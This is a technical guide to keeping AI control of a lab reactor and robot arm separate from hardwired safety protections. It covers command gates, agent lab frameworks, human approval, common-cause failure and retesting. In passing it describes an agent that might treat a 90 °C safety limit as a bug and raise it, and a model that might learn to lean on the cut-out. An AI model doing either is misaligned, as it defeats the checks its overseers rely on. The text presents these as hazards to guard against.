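| Carrying a flask | Controlled halt with the gripper closed | Drive until the halt, then brakes and gripper |
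| Pouring | Flask upright, then halt | Drive, gripper and position sensors |

The model must not carry out these exits itself, since its failure may have triggered them. A small fixed program can turn the flask upright, and the cooling pump's own controller can raise the flow. For each exit, the builder should set a time limit and decide what happens if the exit fails. For example, if the flask is not upright within three seconds, power to the drive could be cut anyway.

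Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. If an operator's permission for the model expires halfway through a pour, there is time to stop in an orderly way. If a hand appears under the flask, the arm has to stop at once, even if it spills some liquid. The model is not allowed to finish the pour in either case, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authority at random points during tests and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator.

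Tokamaks need graded exits too, because plasma control can't simply end at any moment. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes a supervisor built for TCV that can switch from normal operation to a backup, to a shutdown or to measures that lessen the effects of a disruption. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) covers the orderly shutdown itself. The equivalent on the rig would be to try the backup heater power of 40% before switching the heater off, provided the contents are still well below the trip temperature.

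### Learned policies on robot arms

A learned robot policy usually drives the motors through the arm maker's controller. The policy turns camera images into target positions for the joints, and the controller turns these into motor currents. A controller that also caps speed has authority over how fast the arm moves, but the policy still determines where it goes.

Many recent policies compute a short run of movements from one set of images. If a run lasts one second and the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels 25 cm based on old images. The policy may not react to a person who reaches in just after the cameras take those images. The maker's safety controller therefore has to interrupt the run, using its own joint measurements, and the ordinary controller has to discard the remaining targets.

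The Performance Levels of these safety functions are based on failures per hour, a measure that already allows for frequent demands, so a policy that triggers them often doesn't undermine the rating the way it does for the reactor's cut-out. It can still wear out the parts, though. If a brake can withstand 10,000 emergency stops and the policy causes 50 a day, the brake lasts 200 working days.

A laboratory that buys a learned policy should ask what the policy commanded, for how many hours, which protections stayed active, and how often those protections had to stop the arm. The ENEOS case is useful because the accounts of it include the first three facts, but they leave out the fourth.

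### Training safety in or adding it outside

Developers can also train a policy to stay within safe limits. At TCV, Degrave and colleagues ended a simulated run and gave a large penalty whenever the network broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, and the network learned to avoid those limits. The power supplies could also get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, and the network learned to avoid this by commanding higher voltages at that point.

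An outside limit could hardly have done this, because it can block a command but does not plan ahead. Training can also incorporate a plant's know-how. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, told Yokogawa that a reward function built on process control knowledge can make such models highly reliable.

The penalties exist only during training, so if the simulator is wrong, the network has learned to avoid the wrong situations. Degrave and colleagues knew that their simulator represented some conditions poorly and trained the network to stay away from them, but this works only for inaccuracies the developers know about.

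Training also does nothing about a welded relay. Suppose the rig's relay welds once in ten years and the model causes another 1.9 overheatings a year, which makes two demands in total. The formula then gives these results with yearly tests:

| Change | Demands per year | Cut-out failures per hour | Hazardous events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.050 |
| Model never overheats the contents | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0042 |
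| Better cut-out | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0050 |
| Both | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00042 |

A cut-out that fails a tenth as often brings almost the same benefit as a perfect model. Protection outside the model should come first, because the builder can buy a better cut-out with evidence for its failure rate, but nobody can show that the model is perfect.

Training remains worthwhile because every trip causes some loss. With the better cut-out alone, the rig still loses about two batches a year. In a tokamak, an interlock may protect the vessel, but sustaining the plasma requires a good controller.

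The two approaches can also work against each other. If the developer includes the cut-out in the simulator and trips carry no penalty, the model may learn to heat at full power and rely on the cut-out to regulate the temperature. The developer should end the run and penalise the model heavily after each simulated trip, as Degrave and colleagues did for a broken limit.

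## Laboratories run by language-model agents

A language model that runs a laboratory can take part in every step of an experiment, usually as an agent that pursues a goal by calling software tools, for example to read a probe or start a pump. It has the sensing role when its reading of a result determines the next command, and the proposing role when it writes that command. The software between the agent and the equipment controls whether the agent also has actuation authority.

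### One request on the rig

Suppose the rig's operator types "raise the yield". Earlier batches ran at 80 °C, and the agent decides to try 88 °C.

| Stage | What happens | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The operator types the goal | The operator, though nothing can move yet |
| Plan | The agent reads earlier yields and plans an hour at 88 °C | The agent senses and proposes |
| Named command | The agent writes "set target: 88 °C, 60 minutes" | The agent still only proposes |
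| Check | A fixed program compares the command with a list and the 90 °C limit | The program can refuse |
| Approval | The operator reads the command and the batch's ingredients | The operator can refuse |
| Driver | The program that controls the instrument turns the target into heater power, and the command gate limits it | The driver and the gate have actuation authority |
| Heater | The contents warm to 88 °C | The cut-out can remove power but not add it |
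| Result | An analyser measures the yield, and the agent interprets it | The agent senses again and proposes the next batch |

The agent has no actuation authority in any row. It would gain some if it could edit the driver, because it could then decide what every later command does to the heater.

### Ready-made commands or new code

Published designs differ most in how much of the control code the agent may write. In *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), engineers write and review the drivers, and the agent chooses from a catalogue of the drivers' commands. Each command does one thing, such as dispensing a volume. PUDA checks that the command exists and that its inputs have the right type and lie in the allowed range. The agent cannot rewrite a driver during an experiment.

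These checks do not account for the chemistry. If the next batch is dissolved in ethanol, which boils at 78 °C, the checks still accept a target of 88 °C because it is below the 90 °C limit, and the rig fills its enclosure with flammable vapour. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that PUDA does not guarantee the safety of every command, and they leave safety to interlocks, laboratory procedures, human approval and limits in the drivers.

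Osprey, a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lets a language model write new control code. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. An operator asked how the height of the electron beam changes when certain magnets move together and apart again. The system looked up the range of positions in the archive, wrote a script, moved the magnets through 30 positions in each direction and plotted the results. The beam height did not depend noticeably on the direction of movement.

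The measurement took about an hour, and preparing it took a few minutes instead of several hours. The paper calls this a reduction by two orders of magnitude, which would mean, for example, three minutes instead of five hours. A mistake that causes a loss of the beam stops experiments at this facility for at least half an hour.

The model's scripts go through an automatic code inspection, and an operator must approve any script that writes to the control system. Each facility can also list the channels that scripts may write to and set limits for each channel.

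Writing new code makes sense for a rare study that no existing command covers, but each new script can contain a new mistake. On the rig, the agent might write a script that heats at full power until the reading reaches 88 °C. If the reading sticks at 80 °C, the script keeps heating until the cut-out trips. An engineer could make the same mistake in a driver, but a reviewed driver gets tested once and then runs unchanged for months.

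The Advanced Photon Source, another X-ray facility, uses Osprey more cautiously. Osprey mostly reads and analyses data there, according to Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. While searching for the cause of an unwanted beam vibration, the agent triggered a measurement and identified a possible cause, a magnet power supply that now awaits inspection. To measure beam quality, which requires changing settings, the agent chooses the configuration for an existing routine, and that routine runs the scan. Du and colleagues consider this approach more robust wherever a tested routine exists. A chemistry laboratory could reasonably adopt the same rule.

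### Who enforces the limits

A written instruction such as "never exceed 90 °C" cannot enforce a limit, because the model may misread or misapply it. Du and colleagues recommend treating the agent as a fallible operator and placing a gateway between its computer and the control system. The gateway shows the agent a fixed list of channels, mostly read-only, and lets it write only to those a task needs. The restriction holds even if the agent's code changes or a script opens its own connection.

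BAIT MCP is a program that passes an agent's requests to the queue that runs a beamline's instruments. The queue carries out one operation at a time, so during a scan it rejects an agent's command to move a motor, though the agent can still read the motor's position. A person or program that controls the motor directly bypasses this check.

BAIT MCP has no approval step because its designers left approval to the agent software. They warn that agent software without such a step "will actuate hardware without review". On the rig, a technician could switch to a newer agent product and lose the approval step without seeing an error message. Du and colleagues defend the arrangement, arguing that separate approval rules in every tool would be inconsistent and hard for operators to see. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they recommend that the service carrying out an action check the approval itself.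 That is safer for a heater, and operators can still give their approval on a single screen.

### Simulating before acting

*Safe-SDL*, the framework that simulates each command before running it, has three layers. The planning layer contains the language model, the middle layer contains a "safety kernel" that authorises physical actions, and the execution layer runs the equipment. The barrier function that limits commands runs on dedicated hardware in the execution layer, so a fault in the software above should not disable it.

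Its transaction of locking, simulating and testing is called CRUTD, for create, read, undergo, test and do. If a step fails, the system aborts and rolls back. Rollback comes from databases, where software can restore an old record, but it suits physical work poorly because software cannot take a catalyst back out of a reactor. For each physical step, the builder has to replace rollback with a safe exit, such as stopping the pump and turning on the cooling.

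*UniLabOS* (2025) also uses the abbreviation "CRUTD", but for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations on a record of the laboratory's materials. When a pump moves liquid, the system updates the record only after the devices confirm the transfer and, if there is a suitable sensor, its reading matches. A buyer who sees "CRUTD" in a specification would therefore need to ask whether it includes a simulation.

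UniLabOS ran on four real set-ups. One made 5.3 g of an organic compound, and another switched a water electrolyser to a gentler mode when dissolved solids in the water surged. When the researchers disconnected one of three workstations in a battery laboratory, the scheduler paused that workstation's tasks and kept another running.

In UniLabOS, local computers continue with tasks already in their queue when the outside network fails. This helps when a reaction needs constant cooling, but a remote supervisor may be unable to stop a bad plan. The equipment therefore needs a stop button that works without the network.

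*UniLabOS* calls the system a safety kernel that keeps physical execution safe even when an agent's plan is flawed. None of its four demonstrations tested this claim with deliberately flawed plans, and the paper leaves measuring the agent's reliability to future work.

| Design | What it separates | Built | Only proposed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUDA | The agent's choice of commands from the drivers | Runs in several materials laboratories | A simulator for testing protocols | No safety figures |
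| Safe-SDL | Planning, safety kernel and execution | Draws on other groups' systems | The combined framework and a set of safety metrics | No safety figures of its own |
| UniLabOS | The agent's plan from local device control | Four set-ups | Automatic recovery from physical faults | Amount and purity of one product, response to a lost connection |
| Osprey, Advanced Light Source | The model's plan and script from permission to run them | In use in the control room | Use at other kinds of facility | Preparation time for one experiment |
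| Osprey, Advanced Photon Source | Reading from a short list of permitted writes | Data analysis, diagnostics and injector measurements | A way to settle conflicts between agents | No safety figures |

### How strong the evidence is

*Safe-SDL* argues that agents need outside limits because language models do badly on LabSafety Bench, a test in which models read descriptions of laboratory situations and identify hazards, judge procedures or choose an emergency response. The paper says models frequently miss hazards, but its discussion gives no scores and does not name the models. The claim may be out of date for the newest models.

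Even a perfect score would not show that a model can run the rig safely. The benchmark's questions describe the situation to the model, whereas an agent on the rig depends on its instruments. If a temperature probe reads low, a model that answers every safety question correctly may still propose too much heat.

*Safe-SDL* also lists incidents in automated laboratories, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions and mistaken materials. It gives no dates, places or numbers for them. In its most detailed example, an agent proposed adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, the safety kernel refused the command, and the agent changed the plan to drop-by-drop addition over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented case in its account of UniLabOS. However, the case is not among the four demonstrations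 in *UniLabOS* and there are no data from the reactor, so it is better to treat it as an illustration.

The successful trials are also weak evidence that agents can do without limits. *Safe-SDL* would let a system work more independently after it completes a number of operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. After 300 such operations, the upper limit on the incident rate is still about 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a rig that runs 12 batches a day would have an incident about every eight days. The case for separation therefore depends less on known accidents than on the lack of any method for showing that an agent's dangerous errors are rare.

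### What breaks the separation

PUDA lets a coding agent help improve a driver between experiments if people review and validate the change and restart the service. UniLabOS can add a new driver without a restart, after a program has checked the source code for the expected command names and data types. This check does not show what the code will do. For example, a new heater driver could pass because it has the right command name and accepts a number, yet expect power as a share from 0 to 1 and treat anything larger as 1. If the agent then sends 40, meaning 40%, the heater runs at full power.

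Ren and colleagues also suggest letting a coding agent install PUDA and start the services that control the instruments. To do this, the agent needs access to the computers that hold the drivers. The laboratory should withdraw this access before the first experiment, because otherwise only an instruction keeps the agent from changing a driver during a run.

In Osprey, channel limits are configuration settings. Operators can also change the approval settings while the system is running by typing a short command (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). This is convenient for operators, but the agent must not be able to edit the same configuration file or type into the same console. Even an agent with no malicious intent might do so. If it has to finish a protocol at 95 °C and keeps getting an error at 90 °C, it may treat the limit as a bug and raise it.

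To guard against this, Du and colleagues recommend running the agent's code under an account with few permissions, in an environment that contains only the files it needs. On the rig, the limits should be kept on a separate computer that the agent can query for the current values but cannot log in to.

A simulator can miss an agent's error if both rely on the same false assumption. Suppose the agent plans to add a catalyst at 80 °C and takes the heat of reaction from a database, which implies a rise of 8 °C. The simulator uses the same database, predicts 88 °C and approves the plan. The true rise is 45 °C. If the operator adds the catalyst all at once and the mixture reacts within seconds, the contents reach 125 °C, above their decomposition temperature. The cut-out cannot prevent this, because it only switches off the heater.

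Adding the catalyst evenly over 30 minutes would be safe despite the wrong figure, provided each portion reacts before the next arrives. The reaction would heat the contents by 0.025 °C per second, less than the 0.06 °C per second they lose at 80 °C. The controller would hold the temperature with 23% heater power instead of the 37% that the simulation predicts. That difference would reveal the false assumption while someone can still stop the addition. A fixed limit on the addition rate is therefore a good safeguard for an unfamiliar reaction, even if the simulation shows no problem.

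**Unchecked results.** *Safe-SDL* describes an automated system that made both the intended product and an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second type of analysis.

The same error could mislead the agent on the rig. Suppose a batch at 80 °C gives 70% product and 2% by-product, and one at 88 °C gives 62% product and 16% by-product. An analyser that counts both substances as product would report yields of 72% and 78%. The agent concludes that heating raises the yield and proposes 90 °C. The command gate accepts this because every target is within its limit, even though the real yield fell by eight percentage points between the two batches. If the by-product is toxic or unstable, the mistake also creates a hazard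 that no one has planned for.

A second agent that reads the same analyser report adds little protection. Du and colleagues point out that several agents repeating an interpretation of one logbook entry do not confirm it independently. They recommend leaving the numerical analysis to tested software and showing scientists the assumptions, uncertainties and fit errors along with the answer. On the rig, the agent could choose the next temperature only after a second instrument has confirmed the yield.

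### What a human reviewer can catch

All these designs allow human approval, but a reviewer can judge only what the screen shows. At the Advanced Photon Source, a scientist asked an agent for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary visible in an image. The agent fitted a line to the boundary and requested a scan at x = 1000, y = −2624. Few people could tell from these numbers whether the agent had found the right place. Marking the coordinates on the image would make an error easy to see.

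The reviewer also needs to see the script again once it contains the actual numbers. In the magnet experiment, the system first had to look up the range of movement in the archive, so an operator who approved only the initial plan would have agreed to "move from maximum to minimum" without knowing either value. In PUDA's optional approval step, the agent can explain what it intends to do, but the reviewer should compare that explanation with the commands, because a model that has misunderstood the task may give a convincing explanation of the wrong action.

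Workload limits how carefully people can check. If the rig runs 12 batches a day with 40 commands each, approving every command would take eight hours at one minute per command. Approving one complete plan per batch would take an hour at five minutes per plan. The fixed checks can handle the individual commands while the operator concentrates on the ingredients, the highest temperature and anything that differs from the previous batch.

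Habituation is harder to prevent. If one plan in 200 is dangerous, the reviewer sees a dangerous one about every 17 days, and approving the others without reading them does no harm. *Safe-SDL* warns that people become less vigilant when they have too much data to watch, and recommends highlighting anomalies and hiding routine information. That helps only if the program that selects the anomalies flags the dangerous plan.

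There is little evidence on how often reviewers of agents' plans catch errors. Hellert and colleagues made human approval central to Osprey, but they do not report how many plans operators rejected or how many mistakes they missed. Suppose the rig's reviewer sees 12 plans a day, one in 200 is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous ones. About 22 dangerous plans would then arrive each year, and about two would get through. If those two overheat the contents in a way the gate does not recognise, they add two demands a year on the cut-out.

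A laboratory can estimate how often its reviewers miss dangerous plans by planting harmless copies of such plans among the real ones, with the equipment disconnected. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. The true miss rate may be higher if the reviewer knows that a test is under way. A cautious builder would therefore choose the cut-out as if nobody reviewed the plans, and rely on review only to reduce the number of lost batches.

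Each approval should also apply to only one action. Otherwise, an agent could reuse yesterday's approval of 88 °C for today's ethanol batch. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a particular device, change and set of conditions, and checking it again just before the action.

The same rule protects against accidental repeats. If the connection fails after the agent requests 50 ml of catalyst, the pump may have run even though the agent received no reply. If the agent then resends the request, the pump could dispense 100 ml in total when only 50 ml was approved. The driver should give each approved dose its own number and reject any request to dispense that dose again.

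## Testing the separation and keeping it after changes

A drawing may show a cut-out with its own probe even though a technician has since connected the cut-out to the controller's probe. An assessor therefore has to compare the drawing with the equipment, work out how much any shared part matters, and try to make the protection fail.

### Finding the shared parts

For each safety function, the assessor starts at the device that removes the energy and works back to the sensor, listing everything that could disable the function if it failed or was altered. The assessor then makes a second list for the ordinary controller and the model. Any item on both lists needs an explanation.

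| Shared item | Possible harm on the rig | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One low reading misleads the controller and the cut-out | Warm one probe and see whether another display changes |
| Power supply | One voltage surge damages the gate and the cut-out | Follow the cables, then switch off each supply in turn |
| Network | Heavy traffic delays a stop message | Unplug each connection and record what stops working |
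| Processor | A crash disables the heater control and the safety logic | List the programs on each computer, then restart it |
| Software library | Two programs make the same conversion error | Compare the libraries and versions in both programs |
| Write permission | The model's account can change a safety limit | Log in with that account and try |

Testing a shared power supply only by switching it off can miss a serious fault. The cut-out's contactor opens when it loses power, so the rig passes the test, but the supply could still damage both devices by delivering too high a voltage.

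Shared libraries are the hardest to notice. Suppose the gate and a separate temperature monitor have their own probes and computers but use the same library to convert probe voltages into degrees. If the library returns values that are too low above 100 °C, both programs get the same wrong temperature. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of normal software, or two to three if it is well written. A 2,000-line gate could contain about 50 errors, or four to six if well written, which is a good reason to keep it short.

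A shared network can be acceptable if the safety devices at each end detect messages that are lost, late, repeated, corrupted or out of order, for example by using sequence numbers and time limits. Hauke and colleagues report that undetected transmission errors may contribute at most 1% of the permitted dangerous failure rate. For PL d, this limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour. A draft of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) adds a table on transmission errors.

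The assessor should also check what happens after a monitor finds a fault. A program that detects that the heater's only contactor has welded shut cannot stop the heating, and Hauke and colleagues give such detection no credit.

### What a shared sensor costs

Suppose the builder fits two cut-out channels, each with its own probe, logic and contactor. Either can switch off the heater, so the protection fails only if both have failed. Each channel has undetected dangerous failures at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a technician tests both once a year (T = 8,760 hours).

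At time t after a test, the chance that one channel has failed is about λt. If the channels are independent, the chance that both have failed is (λt)². Averaging over the year gives the probability of failure on demand:

(λT)² / 3 = 0.0876² / 3 ≈ 0.0026

Squaring one channel's average of 0.044 gives 0.0019, which is too low because the chance of having failed is highest for both channels at the same time of year, just before the test.

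Now suppose the channels share a probe that accounts for half of each channel's failure rate. The probe alone fails on demand with probability 0.0219. The remaining parts of the two channels add only 0.0006, because both sets have to fail:

(0.5 λT) / 2 + (0.5 λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.0225

Sharing the probe makes the protection nearly nine times as likely to fail on demand and moves it from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1. A single complete channel would fail on demand with probability 0.044, so the second contactor and logic unit only halve that probability. These formulas apply when demands are rare, so a model that often overheats the contents would need the demand-rate calculation as well.

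### The beta factor

Channels without a shared part can still fail together, for example when vapour corrodes both sets of contacts. Engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. For the rig's two channels:

[(1 − β) λT]² / 3 + βλT / 2

The shared probe is equivalent to a β of 50%.

| β | Probability of failure on demand | Compared with independent channels |
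|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0026 | Same |
| 2% | 0.0033 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 0.0065 | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 0.0225 | 8.8 times |
| One channel only | 0.044 | 17 times |

On this rig, two channels with a β of 10% still fail on demand about one-seventh as often as one, so Hauke and colleagues' claim that a β of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of a second channel is too strong here. Their warning matters more for more reliable parts. If each channel failed a tenth as often, adding an independent second channel would reduce the probability of failure on demand about 170-fold, but with a β of 10% the reduction would be less than tenfold.

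### ISO 13849-1's checklist

Builders can rarely measure β, so ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist instead. Hauke and colleagues give the points from the 2015 edition. The examples in the last column are for the rig.

| Measure | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 | Shielded probe cables |
| Different technology, design or physical principles | 20 | An electronic channel and a mechanical thermostat |
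| Physical separation of signal paths | 15 | Cables in separate ducts |
| Protection against overload | 15 | Surge protection |
| Protection against environmental conditions | 10 | Parts that tolerate the heat near the reactor |
| Well-tried components | 5 | Contactors with a long record in similar use |
| Failure analysis during development | 5 | A review of what could disable both channels |
| Training of designers and maintainers | 5 | A course on common cause failure |

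A design in Category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 of the 100 points, and a partly implemented measure scores nothing. The standard's simplified calculation treats 65 points as a β of 2%.

Two identical channels with their cables in the same duct could lose the points for diversity and separation and still score 65, enough to pass the checklist without two of the best defences against a shared mistake. A careful builder would at least vary the technology. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* suggest combining a programmable channel with a hardwired one, or measuring both pressure and temperature.

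Points scored for measures against common cause failure don't make a shared probe redundant, so the builder has to treat it as a single-channel subsystem with its own failure rate. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers usually assess common cause measures separately for each subsystem and must document the assessment.

The checklist suits the arm's door interlock. For a rarely used cut-out, the builder needs IEC 61508, which has its own method for estimating β. The checklist is still a useful prompt there. For machine controls, the 2026 technical report in iTeh's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* includes the common cause factor directly in the failure-rate calculation.

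### A test sequence with pass criteria

DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires at least a functional test of every safety function, in addition to analysis. The pass criteria should come from the specification, which must state what triggers the function, how the machine must respond, how quickly, and when it may restart. The tester should write down the criteria before the test, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

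The sequence below is proposed for this rig and does not come from a standard. The tester fills the reactor with an oil that tolerates 170 °C, corrects the results if the oil warms faster than a batch would, and keeps people away from the arm. Before the first step, the tester puts the cut-out's probe in a hot bath and checks that the contactor opens, because every step relies on the cut-out.

| Step | Pass criterion | What it cannot show |
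|---|---|---|
| 1. Disconnect the model during heating | The backup takes over within 5 seconds, and the arm halts | How the rig handles a connected model that sends bad commands |
| 2. Freeze the model's output at full power but keep its "alive" signal | The gate reduces the power, and the contents stay at or below 90 °C | How the rig handles a frozen thermometer |
| 3. Send the worst permitted commands, singly and together | Temperature, level, speed and position stay within their limits | Whether the tester has thought of the worst combination |
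| 4. Bias each sensor in turn | Only that sensor's reading shifts directly, and the contents stay below 120 °C | How the rig handles two sensors that drift together |
| 5. Cut the network, then restore it | The stop button and cut-out still work, and no old command runs | How the rig handles a slow or unreliable connection |
| 6. Try to change a safety limit from the model's account | The system refuses and logs the attempt, and the device keeps its setting | Whether another account or a software flaw would allow the change |
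| 7. Trip the cut-out at full power | The contents peak below 114 °C, and the heater stays off until a manual reset | How rarely the cut-out fails |

In step 4, a 15 °C error in the gate's thermometer should produce the 102 °C calculated earlier. This does not trip the cut-out, so the tester should also check that the plausibility alarm sounds.

Step 5 has to include reconnection. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, neither the loss nor the return of power or a network connection may cause an unexpected start or prevent a stop, and protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. If the model's request for full power has been queued for ten minutes, the controller must not carry it out when the cable is plugged back in.

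The limit in step 7 is lower than the peak of nearly 117 °C calculated earlier because that figure allowed for a probe reading 3 °C low. With an accurate probe, a peak of 116 °C would mean that something, such as a thicker sleeve around the probe, has used up most of this allowance.

The tester should repeat step 7 with the least liquid that the gate allows. If the vessel is half full, the heat stored in the heater warms the contents by about 16 °C instead of 8 °C. Adding 3 °C for a probe that reads low and about 2 °C for the response time gives a peak of 126 °C, so the batch would decompose even though the cut-out worked. The builder could lower the trip temperature to below about 99 °C or add an interlock that prevents heating when the level is low.

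If the cut-out has two channels, the tester should disable each in turn, because the cut-out may still trip when one has failed. Hauke and colleagues warn that wiring door switches in series can also mask faults, so if the arm's enclosure has several doors wired this way, the tester should open each one separately.

Trip testing is much better for finding wiring mistakes than for measuring reliability. A successful trip shows that the cut-out worked once. The tester would need about 600 trips without a failure to demonstrate a failure probability below 0.005 at 95% confidence by testing alone.

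### Buncefield and Institute

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank had a gauge for the control room and an independent switch that should have stopped the filling. According to *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*, the account British regulators published in 2011, the gauge stuck, and the switch could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the operating position. The supplier had not made clear to the installers and the depot's operator that the padlock was essential.

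The switch was nominally independent of the gauge, but the separation failed because of a detail of the switch's test mechanism. On the rig, every test should therefore end with a second person checking that the tester has reconnected each probe and removed each bypass. The gauge had also stuck 14 times in just over three months. Each time, safety depended more on the switch, which should have prompted someone to check that the switch worked.

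On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board published its investigation in 2011. Interlocks should have stopped operators from feeding a reactive pesticide solution into the vessel before the vessel was hot enough. The heater had trouble reaching that temperature, and operators had become used to bypassing the interlocks. During a restart, too much pesticide accumulated and then decomposed in a runaway reaction.

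More training on interlocks would not have fixed the weak heater. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any motive to defeat a safety function. If operators keep bypassing the rig's door interlock to take samples, a sampling port may improve safety more than a stricter rule.

### Attacks on safety controllers

Failure-rate calculations do not include deliberate attacks. Two channels with very low failure rates would offer little protection against an intruder if both accepted changes over the same network, because the intruder could change the ordinary control program and the safety program on the same day. Intruders have already reached safety controllers in industry.

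ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security and refers designers to other documents. The broader Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties. It also requires that connecting another device to the machine not lead to a hazardous situation.

For the rig, a hardwired cut-out is the simplest defence because it has no program to alter. If the builder needs a programmable safety controller, the controller should accept program changes only when someone turns a key at the cabinet, and an alarm should sound if the key is left in that position. Neither the model nor its developers should have an account on the controller.

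Installing a security update changes software that the assessor has tested, but delaying it leaves a known weakness open. If the controller has no network connection, the update can usually wait until the next planned test. If other computers can reach the controller, it may need the update at once, followed by steps 5 to 7.

### What to retest after a change

According to Hauke and colleagues, dangerous software errors tend to enter during modification, as well as during specification and design, and remain hidden until they cause a failure. A small change can also affect parts that nobody touched.

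| Change | Possible effect on the rig | What to check or repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | More demands on the cut-out | Trial without authority, then steps 1 to 3 |
| New software tool for an agent | A path around the gate | Write permissions, then steps 3 and 6 |
| New chemical | Decomposition at a lower temperature, or heat from the reaction | Hazard analysis, cut-out setting and step 7 |
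| New heater or probe | Wrong values in the gate, or a slower cut-out | Steps 4 and 7 |
| Altered safety limit | Less time to reach a safe state | Calculation of the limit and step 7 |
| Library update | The same new error in two programs | Programs that use the library, then step 4 |

A retrained model should first run alongside the old one, with its commands going only to a log. The builder can then calculate what the gate would have done with each command. If the gate would have intervened in 12 of 100 batches with the new model and in 3 of 100 with the old one, the builder should find out why before installing the new model. The trial can't show how the new model would respond to the effects of its own commands, because those commands never reach the heater. The builder should therefore keep the old version available in case the new one performs badly on the real heater.

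Logs used to train later models should record both the requested power and the power the heater received. Suppose the model outputs a request for 100% power at 88 °C, the gate reduces it to 52% and the batch succeeds. If the log records only the request and the result, the next model may learn that 100% is a good command at 88 °C.

Outside level D, models may not learn during operation, so every update can go through a trial run first.

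A change in chemicals can make the cut-out inadequate even if the equipment stays the same. If a new batch decomposes at 110 °C instead of 120 °C, a trip at 105 °C is too late, because the contents could still reach nearly 117 °C. The trip temperature would have to be about 98 °C or lower. The order form for a new reagent is therefore a good place to ask for its decomposition temperature.

DGUV explains that the 2023 edition's rules for setting safety parameters through software cover only manual changes by authorised people. They do not provide a way for a model to adjust its own limits. A second person should read the new value on the device itself, because the programming screen might show a value that the device never received.

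### Temporary bypasses

Even a short bypass can add more to the probability of failure on demand than equipment failures do. Running the rig for three days a year with both cut-out channels bypassed adds 3/365, or about 0.008. The total rises from 0.0026 to about 0.011, which is outside the SIL 2 band. Stopping the heater during the repair avoids this increase.

When a task requires disabling a protective device, the Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for the mode selector. It must disable all other modes, allow hazardous functions only while someone keeps operating a control, allow them only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from triggering them through the machine's sensors. If the machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

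An operator who has disabled the door interlock to adjust the gripper could move the arm slowly while holding an enabling switch. A learning model cannot hold down a physical switch, so it should have no authority over the arm in this mode.

Each bypass also needs a named owner, a reason, a substitute protection and an end time. A visible tag on the cabinet helps the next shift notice the bypass. If the approval expires before the work is finished, the rig should stop until someone approves an extension.

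### Logs and legal responsibility

From 20 January 2027, new machinery within the scope of the Machinery Regulation must collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its software or configuration. It must also be able to show at any time which installed software it needs for safe operation. Some logs have set periods:

- For five years after each upload of safety software, the machine must be able to keep a log of the version and of data about the intervention.
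- For one year, machines with self-evolving control systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy must retain data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems.

The one-year rule covers the decisions of safety systems, so it does not clearly include every heater command from an ordinary model. A hardwired cut-out has no software decisions to record. The Regulation also limits the use of both logs to demonstrating conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. A laboratory that wants to learn from its safety trips should therefore keep its own log of the model's requests, the gate's responses and the sensor readings. At one 100-byte record per second, this takes about 3 GB a year.

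One year of records is also short for an investigation. If a yearly test reveals a welded contactor, the contactor may have failed soon after the previous test, and the oldest records may already be gone. Keeping the laboratory's log for at least two test intervals would avoid this. The duties may also grow, since the European Union's planned delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's articles on automatic logs and on monitoring after sale.

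Under the Machinery Regulation, a company or laboratory that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the affected machinery and declare that it complies. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

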